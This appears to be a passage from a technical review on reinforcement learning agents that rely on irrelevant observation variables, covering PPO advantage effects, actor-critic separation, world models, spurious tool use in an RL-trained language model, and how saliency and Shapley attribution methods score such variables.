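In the 2023 results, PPO looked especially prone to bad habits. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) traces part of this to an implementation detail. PPO strengthens or weakens an action in proportion to its advantage, Q − V. Suau compared this with using the action's value, Q, directly in a version of Key2Door where the agent can see whether it has the key.

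Suppose an agent is in the cell next to the door and its policy depends only on its location. Even if it has been moving at random, it has the key 83% of the time. Moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. An update based on these values strengthens the move when the agent has the key and does nothing when it doesn't, so the agent learns to move right whether or not it has the key.

The average value in that cell is 0.695, so the advantage of moving right is 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. The rarer case now has the larger effect, and in the opposite direction. If the policy picks the best action 90% of the time, the advantages are 0.006 and −0.994. In general,

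A(s, a) = (1 − p)(Q(s, a) − Q̃)

where p is how often this state and action occur among all the cases the policy treats as the same, and Q̃ is the average value of the other cases. Advantages therefore scale down what the agent does habitually and scale up the exceptions.

PPO already used advantages in 2023, but most implementations normalise them, rescaling each batch to a standard spread. If a batch contains only habitual moves with tiny advantages, normalisation makes those advantages large again. When Suau turned normalisation off in Key2Door, the PPO agents could handle starting next to the door without the key, which they had failed to do with normalisation on. Agents trained on advantages also remained sensitive to the key, whereas agents trained on action-values could lose that sensitivity.

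This evidence comes from three small mazes that Suau and colleagues designed to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks. The formula also assumes that the action-values come at least partly from observed returns. If a network estimated them from the same limited variables, the result would not hold.

### What the critic needs and the actor does not

A network may also encode variables that do not affect the choice of action because the critic needs them to predict future reward. Garcin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It earns reward for accepting sound parts and rejecting defective ones, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. The actor needs only enough information to accept or reject the current part. The critic also needs information about how many parts remain, which depends on the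 level.

Information that identifies the level also makes overfitting possible. For example, an actor might learn that a line with three parts must be the first level, where it should reject the triangle. Garcin and colleagues give an upper bound on the generalisation gap:

gap ≤ √(2D² I(Z_A; L) / |L|)

I(Z_A; L) is the mutual information between the actor's features and the identity of the level, |L| is the number of training levels, and D is a constant that depends on the range of possible returns. If the features contain no information about the level, the gap cannot be positive. Because this is only an upper bound, an actor whose features contain a lot of this information may still generalise well.

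In the Procgen games, a PPO agent's actor kept less information about the level when it had its own layers than when it shared them with the critic. A shared network therefore probably retains, for its critic, details that identify the level and clues to how much reward remains. Separate networks also performed better than a shared network with four times as many parameters.

After separation, the actor's features still contained information that the critic uses. They held 37% more information about future reward than the shared features did. Garcin and colleagues attribute this increase to the critic's influence on training, which leads the agent to collect observations that contain more of this information. The actor's layers extracted about 90% of it both with and without separation.

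PPG, a related algorithm, trains the actor's layers to predict value even when the critic has its own network. Separating the networks in PPG did not reduce the proportion of level information the actor kept, but the agents still performed better than PPO agents. Garcin and colleagues think this is because the varied data in PPG's large training batches helps the actor learn features that apply across levels.

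These measurements concern what the features contain, and the actor's final layer could still ignore everything that the shared layers keep for the critic.

### Training to reproduce the picture

Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts future observations. DreamerV3, for example, trains its world model partly by compressing each image and reconstructing it. Reconstruction penalises errors in the background as well as in the objects that affect reward, so training directly encourages the network to store irrelevant detail.

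Two papers measured the effect in DreamerV3. *StarWM* (2026) tested whether the agent's internal state revealed the shape of a task-relevant object. Accuracy was 100% when the object stayed in one place on a plain background. It dropped as low as 67.6% when the object's irrelevant position varied at random, and more complex distractions lowered it further. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), researchers played 10 recorded movements of a robot arm over 10 different background videos. They compared DreamerV3 with an agent trained to group situations by their relevance to the task. DreamerV3's internal states clustered by background, while the other agent's clustered by what the arm was doing. The other agent performed about as well as DreamerV3 with a third of the parameters.

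An alternative is to take visual features from a network trained on other images and keep them fixed during reinforcement learning. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) tried this with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. The fixed features removed much of the agents' sensitivity to lighting, sky and the appearance of objects, but every agent in the study still depended somewhat on surface appearance.

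### Newer tests, including language models

Later experiments have confirmed the basic finding by breaking the correlation. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a small environment with one variable that affects reward and another that is only correlated with it. SAC agents soon earned high rewards, but did worse when the researchers fixed the second variable at zero. Agents that also learned a model of the reward failed more badly under larger changes, because the model contained the same mistake. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar failure with PPO in the pole-balancing task, after eight spurious variables were replaced with noise.

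Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, found the same kind of shortcut in a language model that they trained by reinforcement learning to use a web search tool and a Python interpreter. They trained it on 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from Python. In each experiment, they added an irrelevant cue to every question of one type. For example, they began each factual question with a line that looked like a label from a web index.

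On a set of school-level mathematics problems, the model made search calls at a rate of 40.1% with the label in front of the problem and 0.9% without it. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so a reward based only on the final answer would have done little to discourage the extra calls. With another cue, an instruction about the format of the answer, accuracy was 12 percentage points lower, so the shortcut can be harmful.

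Cues suggesting Python, attached to the mathematics problems, did not produce a comparable habit. Yang and colleagues connect this to what the model learned during training, when its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% but its accuracy on mathematics stayed at 45–50%. In their experiments, a cue became linked to a tool only if the model had learned to use that tool well. The meaning of the cue also mattered, because Python-like cues attached to factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points.

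The researchers largely removed the habit by changing the reward. They had a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. The increase in searches caused by the label fell from 39.2 points to zero, and accuracy did not drop.

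## Why do many irrelevant variables make a policy harder to explain?

Suppose a robot's policy receives ten variables that affect its reward and 1,000 that don't, and an explanation of its last move highlights fifty of the 1,000. A reader can't tell from the explanation whether the policy responds to those fifty variables or the explanation method has made a mistake.

### Is it the policy or the explanation method?

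A policy ignores an irrelevant variable if changing that variable never changes the policy's action probabilities, whatever values the other variables have. An explanation that gives such a variable any weight is wrong. But if the policy responds to the variable, as the Sonic agents apparently did to the timer, a faithful explanation has to include it. A better explanation method can remove errors, but it can't shorten a faithful account of a policy that uses 1,000 irrelevant variables. The agent's return doesn't show whether its policy ignores irrelevant variables, because policies that rely on them to different degrees can earn the same return.

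Some methods give credit to unused variables by design. *Shapley Sets* (2023) tests this for Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. The test used a function of five variables, plus a copy of one of them that the function did not use. One version of Shapley values measures how much the expected output changes when a variable's value becomes known. It gave credit to the copy because knowing the copy's value reveals the original's. This moved the other variables' scores further from their correct values.

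*Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (2021) reports a similar problem with TreeSHAP, a method for explaining the predictions of groups of decision trees. On data with 200 informative and 200 uninformative variables, TreeSHAP gave credit to variables of both kinds that the trees had not used for the prediction being explained, though it gave less to the uninformative ones.

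A policy can also perform well without completely ignoring the noise. The sparse networks that Grooten and colleagues trained still had some connections to noise variables at the end of training, so their outputs may still have varied slightly with the noise.

### Many small attributions add up

The next calculation, like the others in this section with made-up numbers, is illustrative. Suppose each of the ten relevant variables has an attribution of 1, and each of the 1,000 irrelevant ones has an attribution of 0.02. The totals are

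relevant: 10 × 1 = 10

irrelevant: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20

so two thirds of the total falls on irrelevant variables. Each relevant variable's share drops from 10% to 3.3%.

This dilution is a problem only if someone adds up the attributions or reads them as shares. A ranking of the attributions would still put the ten relevant variables at the top. Adding them up can also exaggerate how much the irrelevant variables matter. If the attributions are the weights of a linear policy whose inputs vary independently with a variance of 1, the relevant variables contribute 10 × 1² = 10 to the variance of the output. The irrelevant ones contribute 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4, which is less than 4% of the total.

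The irrelevant variables affect the output much more if they change together, as pixels do when the lighting changes. If all 1,000 rise by 1, the output rises by 20, twice as much as when all ten relevant variables rise by 1. An explanation should show that the policy is this sensitive to lighting.

Grouping pixels into objects helps if the method changes the whole background at once and measures the effect. Adding up the absolute attributions of the background pixels instead would give the background a score of 20 and make the problem worse. Sparsity, which means setting most of the weights to exactly zero, removes small attributions by removing the weights that produce them, if the policy can do without those weights.

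### Errors can outrank real effects

Many attribution methods estimate their scores from random samples, so the scores contain errors. Suppose the policy ignores all 1,000 irrelevant variables, the real effects are still 1, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The largest of 1,000 standard normal values averages about 3.24, so the highest score among the irrelevant variables averages

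0.3 × 3.24 ≈ 0.97

which is about the size of a real effect. With 10 irrelevant variables it would be 0.46, and with 100,000, roughly the number of values in a Pong image, about 1.3.

The scores of the relevant variables also contain errors. The lowest of their ten scores averages 0.54, and about 36 irrelevant variables will score higher than that. A list of the ten highest scores would contain about three irrelevant variables.

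Even a few irrelevant variables can be enough for one of them to appear important. *DualFlexKAN* (2026) describes a neural network with built-in importance weights, trained on a standard test problem with five relevant and five irrelevant inputs. One irrelevant input got a slightly higher weight than one of the relevant inputs. The paper attributes this to chance correlations in a limited sample. Because the weights are part of the network, the network may actually have used the irrelevant input.

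More samples help when the errors come from the explanation method, but they don't remove the policy's actual responses to irrelevant variables. In the example above, four times as many samples would halve the errors, so the highest score for an irrelevant variable would average 0.49 and the lowest for a relevant one 0.77.

Another remedy is to allow for the number of variables when deciding which scores to believe. *An ensemble learning method for variable selection* (2018) uses simulated data to compare two standard methods, the lasso and stepwise regression, with a method called knockoffs. Knockoffs creates an artificial irrelevant counterpart for each variable and keeps the variable only if it does clearly better than its counterpart. The lasso and stepwise regression each selected more than 15 irrelevant variables on average, while knockoffs selected about one and still found more than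 five relevant variables.

### Searching for the smallest explanation

Some methods look for a set of variables that is enough to determine the action. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation as a set of variables whose current values guarantee the action, whatever values the other variables take. Smaller sets are usually more informative, so the aim is to find the smallest.

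A set of n variables has 2ⁿ subsets, which is 1,024 for 10 variables, about a million for 20, and about 10³⁰⁴ for 1,010. Even if we knew that the answer contained exactly ten of the 1,010 variables, we would still have about 3 × 10²³ sets to choose from.

An algorithm might not need to check them all. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that the problem is easy for a perceptron, a single-layer model, because an algorithm can rank the variables by importance and take the most important first. For networks with more layers, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than the NP-complete problems.

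Finding even an approximately smallest set is hard. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, study an easier version of the problem, in which the variables outside the set take fixed default values. They prove that it is NP-hard to get within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size, for any ε above zero. Listing all n variables already gets within a factor of n if at least one is needed, so no efficient method can do much better in the worst case unless P = NP.

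Real policies may be easier to explain than the worst case. Bassan, Amir and colleagues trained agents with eight inputs to cross a grid, and explained runs of up to 14 steps, which gives at most 112 variables. With a limit of three hours per step, a standard search for the smallest set of variables that explains a run finished in 29.8% of cases. Their best method finished in 99.7% of cases and took 39 seconds on average. It first finds small groups of variables that could change an action, then looks for the smallest set that includes at least one variable from every group.

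A greedy search takes much less computation. It starts with all the variables and tries removing them one at a time, so 1,010 variables need only 1,010 checks. The resulting set is irreducible, meaning that removing any remaining variable would break the guarantee, but it may not be the smallest. On the grid, a greedy method took about a second and returned 18 variables on average, compared with 7 for the smallest sets.

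Each check can still be slow, because it has to prove that no change to the other variables would alter the action. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds up the checks by merging neurons that behave alike, and the guarantee still holds for the original network. Other methods test sampled values instead of proving the result, so they lose the guarantee, and the samples can combine values in ways that did not occur in training.

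Returning a single set can also hide other explanations. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most nontrivial tasks have several irreducible sets. Suppose a Pong agent moves up whenever the ball or the opponent's paddle is above it. When both are above it, either one is enough to explain the move, and a method that returns only "the ball" doesn't show that the agent also responds to the opponent's paddle.

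If the policy responds slightly to all 1,000 irrelevant variables, an explanation that strictly guarantees its output may have to include nearly all of them. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) discuss a looser definition, under which the output only has to stay the same with some minimum probability. This allows shorter explanations but permits exceptions. They also prove that, for a fixed dataset, an efficient algorithm can find an irreducible set of variables that explains a model's average behaviour, whereas finding one for a single decision is NP-hard. Explaining a whole policy can therefore be easier, in this respect, than explaining a single decision.

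Computing exact Shapley values also requires evaluating all 2ⁿ subsets of the n variables. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) trained neural networks to predict the values instead. They tested this on agents playing the code-breaking game Mastermind, and the networks needed about as much training with 36 variables as with 24. In one example, the empty rows of the board correctly received almost no credit. But computing exact values was infeasible for games of this size, so the researchers could not measure how accurate the approximations were.

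### One situation in a million versions

Irrelevant variables also multiply the number of situations that an explanation of the whole policy has to cover. If the corridor has 20 lamps that can each be on or off, there are about a million situations for each position of the robot.

Irrelevant variables are a problem for explanations made of examples. Saulières, in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes policy summaries that consist of critical states or sequences of states and actions. A method that chooses varied examples may fill its summary with different lamp patterns. A surrogate tree can also grow larger by splitting on the lamps if the policy responds to them.

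Grouping similar observations into clusters doesn't necessarily help. Suppose all 1,010 variables are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. The squared distance between two observations chosen at random averages 2,020. If they agree on all ten relevant variables, it averages 2,000. The difference of 20 is small compared with the standard deviation of these squared distances, which is about 90, so the clusters would reflect mostly noise.

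The calculation assumes that the irrelevant variables vary independently and that the method compares raw observations. A background video may have thousands of pixels but only a few scenes, so it would multiply the number of situations by much less. Comparing the policy's action probabilities avoids the problem if the policy ignores the background, but it also groups situations where the policy takes the same action for different reasons.

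Beechey and Şimşek's results suggest that the amount of training their method needs can depend more on the number of states than on the number of variables. In simple grid worlds, the method needed more training as the number of states grew, but adding variables without adding states made little difference. In Mastermind, however, the amount of training stayed about the same even as the number of states grew several thousandfold.

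### People find reasons for what is highlighted

People tend to assume that a highlighted variable matters, and they can usually think of a reason why. If an explanation highlighted a red lamp in the corridor, someone might say the robot treats red as a warning. The more variables there are, the more likely it is that a highlighted one will suggest a plausible reason. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) predicts that interpreting its scores will become harder and more subjective as the number of variables grows. Researchers have often published such interpretations of saliency maps without testing them.

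Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give an example from criminal justice. COMPAS, a proprietary program widely used in the United States to predict whether someone will reoffend, may need more than 130 variables. The news organisation ProPublica found that race was important in an approximation to COMPAS, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race beyond what age and criminal history explained. Rudin and colleagues argue that this conclusion does not follow, although they say it remains unclear how COMPAS depends on race.

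Using fewer variables makes a table of data easier to interpret, but it helps less with images. Rudin and colleagues point out that a single pixel means little on its own, and that few people would find an image classifier understandable just because it used only a few pixels. Grouping pixels into objects gives the reader more meaningful items to interpret, but checking that the interpretation is right still requires an intervention, such as turning the red lamp green.

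### Does explanation quality fall as irrelevant variables are added?

Few studies vary the number of irrelevant variables and measure how good the resulting explanations are, and there may be none that do this for trained reinforcement learning policies. A good test would have two parts. Researchers could add inputs that are disconnected from a finished policy, so that any attribution to them is an error. They could also train new policies with the extra inputs connected and check the explanations against the policies' measured responses.

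In the closest experiment, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (*Discovering What You Can Control*, 2026) added 6, 50 or 100 distractors to simulated robots' observations and tried to identify the original variables, all of which the robots' actions could affect. Their method tests whether each variable behaves differently when the robot acts at random than when it follows another policy, and corrects for the number of variables tested. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of selected variables that are correct with the share of correct variables found, and is 1 for a perfect selection. For a running robot with 17 original variables, F1 was 0.99 with 6 distractors, 0.97 with 50 and 0.98 with 100.

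A method based on gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly, scored only 0.44–0.50 with 50 distractors. But the researchers applied it to a model of how the robot moves, not to a policy, so the result doesn't show how well gradients explain policies. They also reported its score only for 50 distractors in this comparison.

In the experiment, the distractors impaired training. A robot arm with 6 original variables had an average return of 925 without distractors, 748 with 6 distractors, and 12 with 50 distractors. A walking robot with 24 original variables still did well with 50 distractors. Liu and colleagues conclude that the ratio of distractors to original variables predicts failure better than the number of distractors does.

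Research on reward models, which learn what to reward from people's preferences, has a similar gap. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports that performance on a robot-arm task fell almost linearly as the number of distractors grew. The researchers used gradients to see what the reward model had learned, but the reported trend covers only performance, not how accurately the gradients showed this.

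Studies outside reinforcement learning more often score explanations against known answers, but many keep the number of irrelevant variables fixed. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tests attribution methods on data where 15 of the 20 variables are noise. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) instead varies the correlation between variables. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it, performed up to 90% worse when the variables were almost perfectly correlated.

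Correlation also had a large effect in Liu and colleagues' experiment. In one test, they kept the number of distractors fixed and let a hidden signal influence both the robot's actions and 12 of the distractors. The F1 score of a method that selects variables by their statistical dependence on the actions fell from 0.92 to 0.40, while the score of the method that randomises actions stayed at about 0.95.

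## How do saliency maps and Shapley values score observation variables?

An attribution method changes or removes part of an observation, either in the actual input or mathematically, and measures the effect on one of the network's outputs. Methods differ in how they make the change and which output they measure, and both choices affect an irrelevant variable's score.

A made-up Pong policy makes the methods easier to compare. It chooses between moving up and moving down by computing a number called a logit for each action. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The logit for moving down is always 0, and the logit for moving up is

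u = 2x + 0.1w + 0z

Here x is the height of the ball above the paddle, and w and z are the brightnesses of two background pixels. Neither pixel affects reward, but the policy responds weakly to w and ignores z. All three variables currently equal 1.

### Gradients

Gradient saliency, also called Jacobian saliency, scores each input by the derivative of an output f:

S_i = |∂f/∂x_i|

For the logit u, the scores are 2 for x, 0.1 for w and 0 for z. A variable that never changes the output has a gradient of zero everywhere, so this method always scores ignored variables correctly. But a variable that the network uses can also score zero, because the gradient is the slope at the current observation. For example, a policy that reacts to a lamp only above a certain brightness has a slope of zero while the lamp is dim. The score also doesn't reflect how much a variable varies. If w varied by 100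 and x by 1, w would move the logit by 10 and x by 2, even though the score of w is twenty times lower.

Gradients take little computation, because one backward pass through the network scores every input. The main complaint is that the resulting maps are hard to read. According to *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, this is because moving an image in the direction of its gradient tends to produce something that no real screen would show. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared several gradient methods on agents playing Breakout and Seaquest, and found that plain gradients highlighted a lot of noise along with the important features.

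The researchers got their steadiest maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals while passing the gradient back through the network. The method also helped them debug an agent that was already scoring more than 3,000 points. The gradients were strong but chaotic in the part of the network that estimated the state's value, and the researchers found two programming errors there.

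Guided backpropagation can give credit to a variable that the network ignores. Suppose a variable z feeds two identical hidden units, and the output adds one and subtracts the other. The two effects cancel, so the ordinary gradient is zero. Guided backpropagation discards the negative effect and gives z a positive score. Earlier tests on image classifiers suggested that the method acts partly as an edge detector, highlighting outlines regardless of what the network has learned. Rosynski and colleagues dispute this for reinforcement learning agents, but they judged their maps by eye.

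### Blurring part of the screen

Perturbation methods change the input and run the network again. The method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* blurs a small area around a location (i, j):

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

I is the original image, A is a blurred copy, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The weights in M are highest at (i, j) and fade gradually, to about 60% of the peak five pixels away and 1% fifteen pixels away. Blurring the ball makes its position less certain, whereas covering it with a grey square would add new edges and colours. The method then scores the location separately for the actor and the critic:

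S_π(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

S_V(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

where π_u is the list of logits. The researchers did this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred copies of an 80 × 80 image. The two maps often differed. In one Space Invaders frame, the actor's map marked the alien that the agent was about to shoot at, while the critic's map also marked one it had just destroyed.

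Squaring the change in the logit shrinks the scores of weak variables relative to strong ones. If we set each variable in the Pong example to zero in turn, the scores are ½ × 2² = 2 for the ball (x), ½ × 0.1² = 0.005 for w and 0 for z. The ball's effect on the logit is 20 times that of w, but its score is 400 times as high. But one blur covers many pixels, so small effects can add up. If a blur changed 20 pixels like w by 1 each in the same direction, the logit would change by 2, and that patch of background would score as high as the ball.

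A pixel that the network ignores can also get a positive score if it is close to the ball, because the blur around it reaches the ball. Conversely, an area of uniform colour scores zero even if the policy depends on that colour, because blurring leaves the area unchanged.

S_π is also positive for a variable that adds the same amount to every logit, even though the policy ignores that variable because the action probabilities stay the same. The researchers computed S_π from logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did.

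### Scoring the chosen action

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) describes a method that works with whole objects. It finds each object by comparing parts of the image with stored templates, masks the object, and measures the change in the estimated value of the chosen action â:

S = Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â)

where s′ is the masked observation. If the object never affects this value, the score is zero. A weak effect gives a small score in proportion, since the formula has no squaring. But the score doesn't distinguish variables that affect the choice of action from variables that only help to predict return. For example, masking the corridor robot's bonus signal would lower the value of going right from 8 to 3 and give the signal a score of 5, although going right is the best action either way.

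Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method called SARFA to deal with this. It requires a feature to be specific to the chosen action, meaning that the feature affects this action's value more than the others', and relevant to it, meaning that the feature does not mainly affect the other actions. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert the action-values into relative preferences with a softmax, P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b).
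2. Measure specificity as the drop in preference for the chosen action, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).
3. Leave out the chosen action, compute the preferences among the remaining actions before and after the change, and measure how far they differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL, which is zero if they are identical. Then set K = 1/(1 + D_KL).
4. Combine the two with a harmonic mean, S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), which is low if either Δp or K is low.

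Masking the bonus signal lowers every action-value by 5, which leaves the preferences unchanged, so Δp and S are both zero. S is also zero for a variable that the network ignores. Compared with Δp alone, S gives weak responses slightly more prominence relative to strong ones. With K = 1, a Δp of 0.5 gives an S of 0.67 and a Δp of 0.01 gives 0.02, so the ratio between them falls from 50 to about 34.

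A network can respond to a variable that has a SARFA score of zero. For example, if a background colour only changes the order of the actions that the agent did not choose, Δp can be zero and so can the score. SARFA is therefore suited to explaining a single move, but not to finding every irrelevant variable that the policy responds to.

To test whether the maps helped people, Puri and colleagues gave forty chess players fifteen puzzles. The players solved 72% of the puzzles with SARFA maps, 57% with no map, 41% with maps that used the blur method's scoring formula, and 25% with maps based on the change in Q. Puri and colleagues describe the last result as marginally better than no map, but their figures contradict this. The players benefited from seeing which pieces mattered to the right move, so the experiment tests how useful the maps are, not how faithfully they explain the program's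 choice of move.

### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. In its basic form, unit i receives

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) R_j

where a_i is the unit's activity, w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j in the layer above, and R_j is the relevance of unit j. Each unit passes down all its relevance, so the total stays the same, apart from any share taken by constant terms. In the Pong example the logit is 2.1, of which x gets 2, w gets 0.1 and z gets nothing.

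For networks whose hidden units output zero when their input is negative, the basic rule amounts to multiplying each input by its gradient. An ignored variable therefore gets a score of zero, but so does any variable whose current value is zero. If the ball were level with the paddle, x would be 0 and would get no relevance, even though moving the ball would change the policy's output. Some versions of the rule treat positive and negative contributions differently, so they can give credit to an ignored variable whose effects cancel, as guided backpropagation does.

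*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses relevance propagation because the resulting maps are usually sharper than gradient maps and take less computation than perturbation maps. It sums the scores within each object to track what agents respond to during training. It also repeats the key results with gradients and perturbation, because different methods can produce different maps and there is no known correct map to compare them with.

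### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Suppose a parliament has two parties with 49 seats each and one with 2 seats. No party has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so each party's Shapley value is one third.

To apply this to a network, let v(C) be the output when only the variables in the set C are known. With n variables in all, the Shapley value of variable i is

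φ_i = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] (v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C))

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. This is the same as revealing the variables one at a time in a random order and averaging how much v changes when i is revealed. The values add up to the difference between the output with everything known and the output with nothing known. They also obey a rule called nullity: if adding i never changes v(C), whatever C is, then φ_i = 0.

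Nullity guarantees no credit only for a variable that never affects v, and a variable the network ignores can still affect v. The network cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so computing v requires choosing how to fill them in, and that choice determines which variables get credit.

### A variable and its exact copy

Suppose x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and z always equals x. The agent moves up with probability x, so its policy never uses z. In the current observation, both variables are 1, so the agent moves up.

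One way to fill in a missing variable is to draw it from its conditional distribution, meaning the values it takes when the known variables have their current values. If z is known to be 1, then x must be 1 as well. The other way is to draw the missing variables independently of the known ones, so that x is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever z is. The policy's expected outputs are then:

| Known variables | Conditional filling-in | Independent filling-in |
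| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x | 1 | 1 |
| z | 1 | 0.5 |
| x and z | 1 | 1 |

Variable x can be revealed first or second. With conditional filling-in, it adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so

φ_x = ½(0.5 + 0) = 0.25

and φ_z is also 0.25. With independent filling-in, x adds 0.5 in either position and z never adds anything, so φ_x = 0.5 and φ_z = 0.

Both answers are correct because the two methods measure different things. Conditional filling-in measures how much knowing a variable helps someone predict the action, and knowing z helps as much as knowing x. Independent filling-in measures how the network's output changes when the variable changes, and changing z does not affect the output.

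The conditional values depend only on what the policy does in situations that occur. Suppose the policy's output were αx + (1 − α)z, a small version of the linear example of overfitting. The conditional values would be 0.25 each for every α, while the independent values would be 0.5α and 0.5(1 − α), which show how much the policy relies on each variable. That reliance matters if the copy might fail later, as the irrelevant features did on new levels in that example.

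Redundant variables also dilute the conditional values. With 99 copies of x, each of the 100 variables would get 0.005, so it would be impossible to tell from these values which one the policy uses. Conditional filling-in could also credit the timer in Sonic, which correlates with progress, even if the network's output did not depend on it. A variable independent of everything the policy uses gets zero from both methods.

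Independent filling-in has its own drawback, because it runs the policy on inputs that could never occur, such as x = 1 with z = 0. The simple formula still gives a sensible answer there, but a neural network has not been trained on such inputs, so its output on them might not reflect how it normally behaves. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* mainly uses conditional filling-in for this reason. It also argues that guaranteeing a score of zero for unused variables matters little in practice, because trained networks tend to use every input at least slightly. This argument is weaker when most inputs are irrelevant, because we then want to know how slightly the network uses each one, and conditional values can't separate slight use from correlation.

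Conditional filling-in is also harder to compute because it requires the probability of each situation given every possible subset of the variables. In a large environment, a researcher has to estimate these probabilities from the agent's experience.

### Behaviour, performance and predictions

Earlier researchers had applied Shapley values to agents' policies or value functions without working out what the results meant. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* analyses them for three targets: behaviour (the probability of an action), performance (the return the agent actually gets), and prediction (the value function's estimate of that return).

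For performance, the researchers hide some variables in one state, let the agent choose its action from the rest, and give it full information everywhere else. Its action probabilities with only the variables in C are

π_C(a | s) = E[π(a | S) | S_C = s_C]

which is its average behaviour over the situations that look the same on those variables. The value v(C) is the resulting expected return.

The 2025 framework illustrates the three targets with a self-driving car that passes two road signs. The first shows an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles. The second shows an arrow to the left and 2 miles. Each move costs 1 and arriving earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. With conditional filling-in, the Shapley values are:

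| Target | Arrow and distance at the first junction | Arrow and distance at the second junction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |
| Performance | 0 each | 2.5 each |
| Prediction | −0.25 each | 0.25 each |

At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the sign affects the car's behaviour but not its return. At the second junction, a wrong turn ends the journey, and guessing would reduce the expected return from 9 to 4. The predictions are relative to the average of 8.5. The distance gets half the credit in every case, although the car could be following only the arrow. If it were, filling in the variables independently would give the arrow 0.5 for behaviour and the distance 0.

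A policy may therefore still use a variable whose performance score is zero. *BXRL* (2026) adds that a variable can be important to how the environment works and still score zero, if the agent doesn't need it to make good decisions. The paper proposes replacing return with any numerical measure of behaviour, to find which variables contribute to a particular habit.

A variable can also get a nonzero score when the best action does not depend on it. Jong and Stone's tests indicated that in the simulated taxi game, the destination should not affect the agent's choice while the passenger is still waiting. But the 2023 paper found that the destination had a negative effect on performance at that stage, because when the passenger's location is hidden, knowing the destination makes the agent more likely to drive there too early. The score reflects how the agent would act with missing information,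 though no information is missing in normal play.

Combining these scores into a global explanation is also difficult. A proof in the 2025 framework shows that a variable's behaviour scores always average to zero over the situations the agent meets, because the positive and negative scores cancel. The same is true of prediction scores. Performance scores can have a nonzero average, but the researchers say it is unclear how useful that average is.

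Beechey and Şimşek trained networks to predict Shapley values instead of calculating them exactly. In a version of Mastermind with 8 variables and 53 states, small enough to compute the correct values, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 would mean a typical error of 0.1 in each score, so this bound alone does not ensure that the method can tell a weak response from none. They also stopped using a network to fill in missing variables and instead drew a single random sample at each training step, which halved the total training time and made the scores more accurate.

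### How the methods compare on trained agents

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compares five perturbation methods on deep Q-networks that played four Atari games. The first test randomised the network's layers one by one, starting with the output layer. This should change any map that depends on what the network has learned. Randomising the output layer changed the blur method's maps only a little. Replacing the method's formula, which covers all actions, with one that covers only the chosen action largely fixed this.

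The second test began with a fully hidden image and uncovered about 1.2% of the pixels at a time, in the order given by the saliency map. If the map is right, the network's output should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. The researchers measured this for the chosen action's advantage and for its Q-value, which mostly reflects how good the situation is. These are some of the average areas when black pixels hid the image:

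| Method | Pac-Man, advantage | Pac-Man, Q-value | Frostbite, advantage | Frostbite, Q-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covering with black squares | 1.23 | 3.08 | 0.59 | 5.65 |
| Blur | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| SARFA | 1.70 | 0.83 | 1.22 | 1.53 |
| Random map | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

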